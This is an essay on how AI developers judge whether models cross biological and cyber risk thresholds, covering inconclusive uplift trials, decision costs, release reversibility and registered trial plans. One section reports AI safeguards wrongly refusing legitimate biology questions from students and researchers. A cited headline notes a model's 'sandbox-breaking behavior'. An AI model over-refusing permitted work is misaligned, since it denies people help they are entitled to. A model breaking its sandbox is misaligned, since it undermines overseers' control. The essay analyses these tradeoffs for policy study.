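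Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such a study ended. In cases like this, Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution. It added that its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

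Like the reversed test, Anthropic's current policy puts the burden of proof on those who claim a model is safe. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this recommendation in all circumstances, but it does commit to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists this among the commitments that apply regardless of what competitors do.

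However, Anthropic says in the same policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. This leaves room for judgement, but it also prevents outsiders from checking a verdict against a margin fixed in advance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a revised threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. A revision can be an improvement, but it makes verdicts from before and after it harder to compare.

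Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a model that fell below a threshold but still got extra safeguards. Anthropic treated the model as able to help with known weapons but not novel ones, because it had several of the weaknesses that had kept Claude Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. For cybersecurity, it chose a temporarily wider safety margin while it worked on reducing wrongful blocks.

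The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic's decision to place the later Mythos 5.2 below the novel-weapons threshold, but complains that nobody can tell what result would have crossed it. In one exercise with biologists, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders had never given any report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a margin set beforehand, a reader can't tell whether the decision should rest on the first figure, which sounds alarming, or the second, which sounds reassuring.

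OpenAI's framework includes a formal response to inconclusive evidence. The company's Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which may include a laboratory study. OpenAI also commits to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. It treats the result of any one-time test as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find better ways to use the model. The framework sets no deadline for the deep dive and has no rule for one that is itself inconclusive, which is a likely outcome for a small uplift trial.

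OpenAI applied this approach to cybersecurity in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI's Astra model did well enough in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out its highest risk level, "Critical". While testing continued, OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them. This evidence came from tests of the model and expert assessments, not a trial with people, but the same reasoning applies to an inconclusive trial.

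Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI described a safety review before each new stage of development and said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. It accepted that these requirements slow its releases.

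### The case against too much caution

Safeguards also block legitimate work. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it restricted most biology questions. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist argues that these restrictions blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The biologist also argues that the company was making strong claims about biological risk with little public evidence. This second complaint is partly fair, since nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of a 2026 model. But the lack of evidence doesn't rule out serious uplift, so it is a better reason to run trials than to remove safeguards.

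Anthropic has since narrowed the restrictions. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*, Fable 5 passed about 85% fewer biology requests to another model in testing after an update. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the other model, so much of the remaining burden fell on professional researchers. In November 2026, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reported a further 40% fall in biology blocks from Fable 5.1 to 5.2. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are just as robust.

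More precise safeguards change the decision threshold. If a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 20%, and the 11% probability at 7 against 6 would justify relaxing. If better classifiers cut the cost of a false alarm by 85%, a miss becomes about 27 times as costly as a false alarm, and the threshold falls to 3.6%. The same result would then justify keeping the safeguards, because they do so much less damage. (This assumes that the cost is proportional to the number of blocked requests and that the safeguards remain as effective.)

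This supports Righetti's advice, in his post for METR, to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. He writes that classifiers for biological and chemical risks probably took teams of engineers months to develop, and that using them early gives a company time to reduce wrongful refusals.

A developer can also give different users different levels of access. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms, Fable 5 for general use, with biology and cybersecurity blocks, and Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted. It later let other organisations apply for access. Verified access reduces the harm a false alarm does to researchers who qualify, but it does little for a student or a scientist at an institution the company doesn't know.

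Another argument for relaxing strict safeguards is that they prevent little harm if a rival already offers the same help without them. In the formula, this lowers M. OpenAI's framework lets the company reduce its safeguards in that situation, but only if it has rigorously confirmed what the rival offers, expects no meaningful increase in overall risk, announces the change and stays more protective than the rival. Those conditions are sensible, because otherwise each developer could cite the others as a reason to relax.

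#### Reversible and irreversible releases

Righetti argues that a developer can tolerate more uncertainty when it can reverse the release. The formula shows how much more. Suppose a miss does four times as much harm per month as a false alarm. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers and runs a new trial every six months, either mistake lasts about six months. The ratio of harms is then 4 and the threshold is 20%, so the developer could relax the safeguards after a result of 7 against 6.

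If the company instead publishes the model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards. The company then chooses between publishing now and waiting six months for the next trial. A miss could last five years or more, ten times as long as the delay. The ratio therefore rises to 40 and the threshold falls to 2.4%, so the same 11% is far too high to publish.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, makes the related argument that when a company serves a model online, people will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse happens, so the company can withdraw the model in time. This argument is more convincing for cyberattacks than for biology, where the first visible misuse could be an outbreak. Withdrawing a model also can't remove what its users have already learned.

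### Errors across a series of releases

Most developers release several models a year, so even a small error rate adds up. If ten harmless models each have a separate trial with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the trials are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

The same arithmetic applies to misses. The table assumes that every model in the series is dangerous.

| Number of models | At least one miss: 5% per trial | 20% per trial | 64% per trial |
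|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 64% |
| 3 | 14% | 49% | 95% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

The 5% column applies if uplift is exactly at the margin and safeguards stay in place after an inconclusive result. The other columns apply if safeguards are relaxed after any non-significant result. One is for a trial with 80% power, and the other is for the 36% power that Hong and colleagues calculated for detecting a doubling of the odds in the Active Site trial.

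If the developer responds to an alarm by restoring the safeguards on its older models too, the main concern is how long dangerous models go undetected. The average number that pass before the first alarm is (1 − power) ÷ power, which is 0.25 at 80% power and 1.8 at 36%. With one model and one trial every six months, the average delay is about six weeks at 80% power and eleven months at 36%. For models with published weights, however, even one miss can be permanent.

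Lowering the significance level, the usual remedy for repeated testing, makes misses more common. A level of 0.5%, which Kelly and colleagues recommend for new claims, reduces the chance of any false alarm across ten harmless models to about 5%. But with 64 people per arm, each trial would then miss a doubling more than half the time. A misuse programme should instead tighten the test that allows it to relax safeguards. If the AI system gives no uplift, lowering that test's error rate to 0.5% means that ruling out a 20-point uplift takes 94 people per arm instead of 50.

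These figures change if the trials share data. Suppose a developer reuses one control arm for ten models, and that arm did unusually well by chance. All ten models will then appear to give less uplift than they do, and the developer could miss several dangerous ones at once. An unusually weak control arm would produce several false alarms. Borrowing data from the same earlier trial has a similar effect.

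A series of releases can also cross the margin even if no single release does. If each model adds 4 points of uplift and the developer compares it only with its predecessor, no comparison will come near the 15-point margin, but the fourth model will be 16 points above the starting level. The developer therefore needs a fixed baseline. OpenAI measures help for novices against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic suggests a world with only the AI models of 2023 as a baseline for novel weapons. Both baselines are hard to recreate in a trial, but the developer can give the control arm the same tools each time it tests a new model.

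### The registered plan and its simulations

Kelly and colleagues recommend setting the threshold for practical importance before the analysis, considering equivalence tests for claims of little or no effect, and recording every departure from the registered plan. An uplift team also has to register the decisions that follow from each verdict. A plan for the imagined trial could include these entries:

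| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Endpoint | Completing the whole task, with dropouts counted as failures |
| Control arm | Internet access without chatbots or AI summaries |
| Margin | 15 percentage points and a risk ratio of 2; both upper limits must be lower |
| Looks | One, at 32 of 64 people per arm; Pocock boundary for uplift, O'Brien–Fleming for reassurance |
| Prior | Flat for the AI arm; earlier control data for the uplift analysis only |
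| Discount | 100 earlier control participants at a quarter weight |
| Cost ratio | 19 to 1, set by a panel outside the company |
| Default action | Keep strict safeguards, offer verified access, run another trial within six months |

Before recruiting anyone, the team should simulate the whole plan, including the default action. The main scenarios are no uplift, uplift exactly at the margin, and a doubling of the success rate. The team should repeat each with misleading earlier data, with more dropouts in one arm, and with a model that changes halfway through. For each scenario, it should count how often the trial gives each verdict and how often the developer would wrongly relax or keep the safeguards.

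The most important variation is a success rate far below the planned one, as happened to Active Site. Suppose the team plans for a 20% success rate without AI, but the true rate is 5% and AI doubles it to 10%. With 64 people per arm and the 15-point margin as the only criterion, a single final analysis would rule out uplift above the margin about 69% of the time. If AI instead doubled the planned rate from 20% to 40%, the analysis would do so only about 1% of the time. Ruling out uplift above 15 points would be correct at the lower rate, where the uplift is only 5 points, but a developer could then relax its safeguards without noticing that AI doubles the number of people who succeed.

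The limit on the risk ratio prevents this, but it makes reassurance much harder to get. A system that gives no uplift would pass that test about 62% of the time at a 20% success rate, but only about 19% of the time at a 5% success rate. From the simulation, the team would learn that its trial will probably be inconclusive if few people finish, while there is still time to choose an easier endpoint or recruit more participants.
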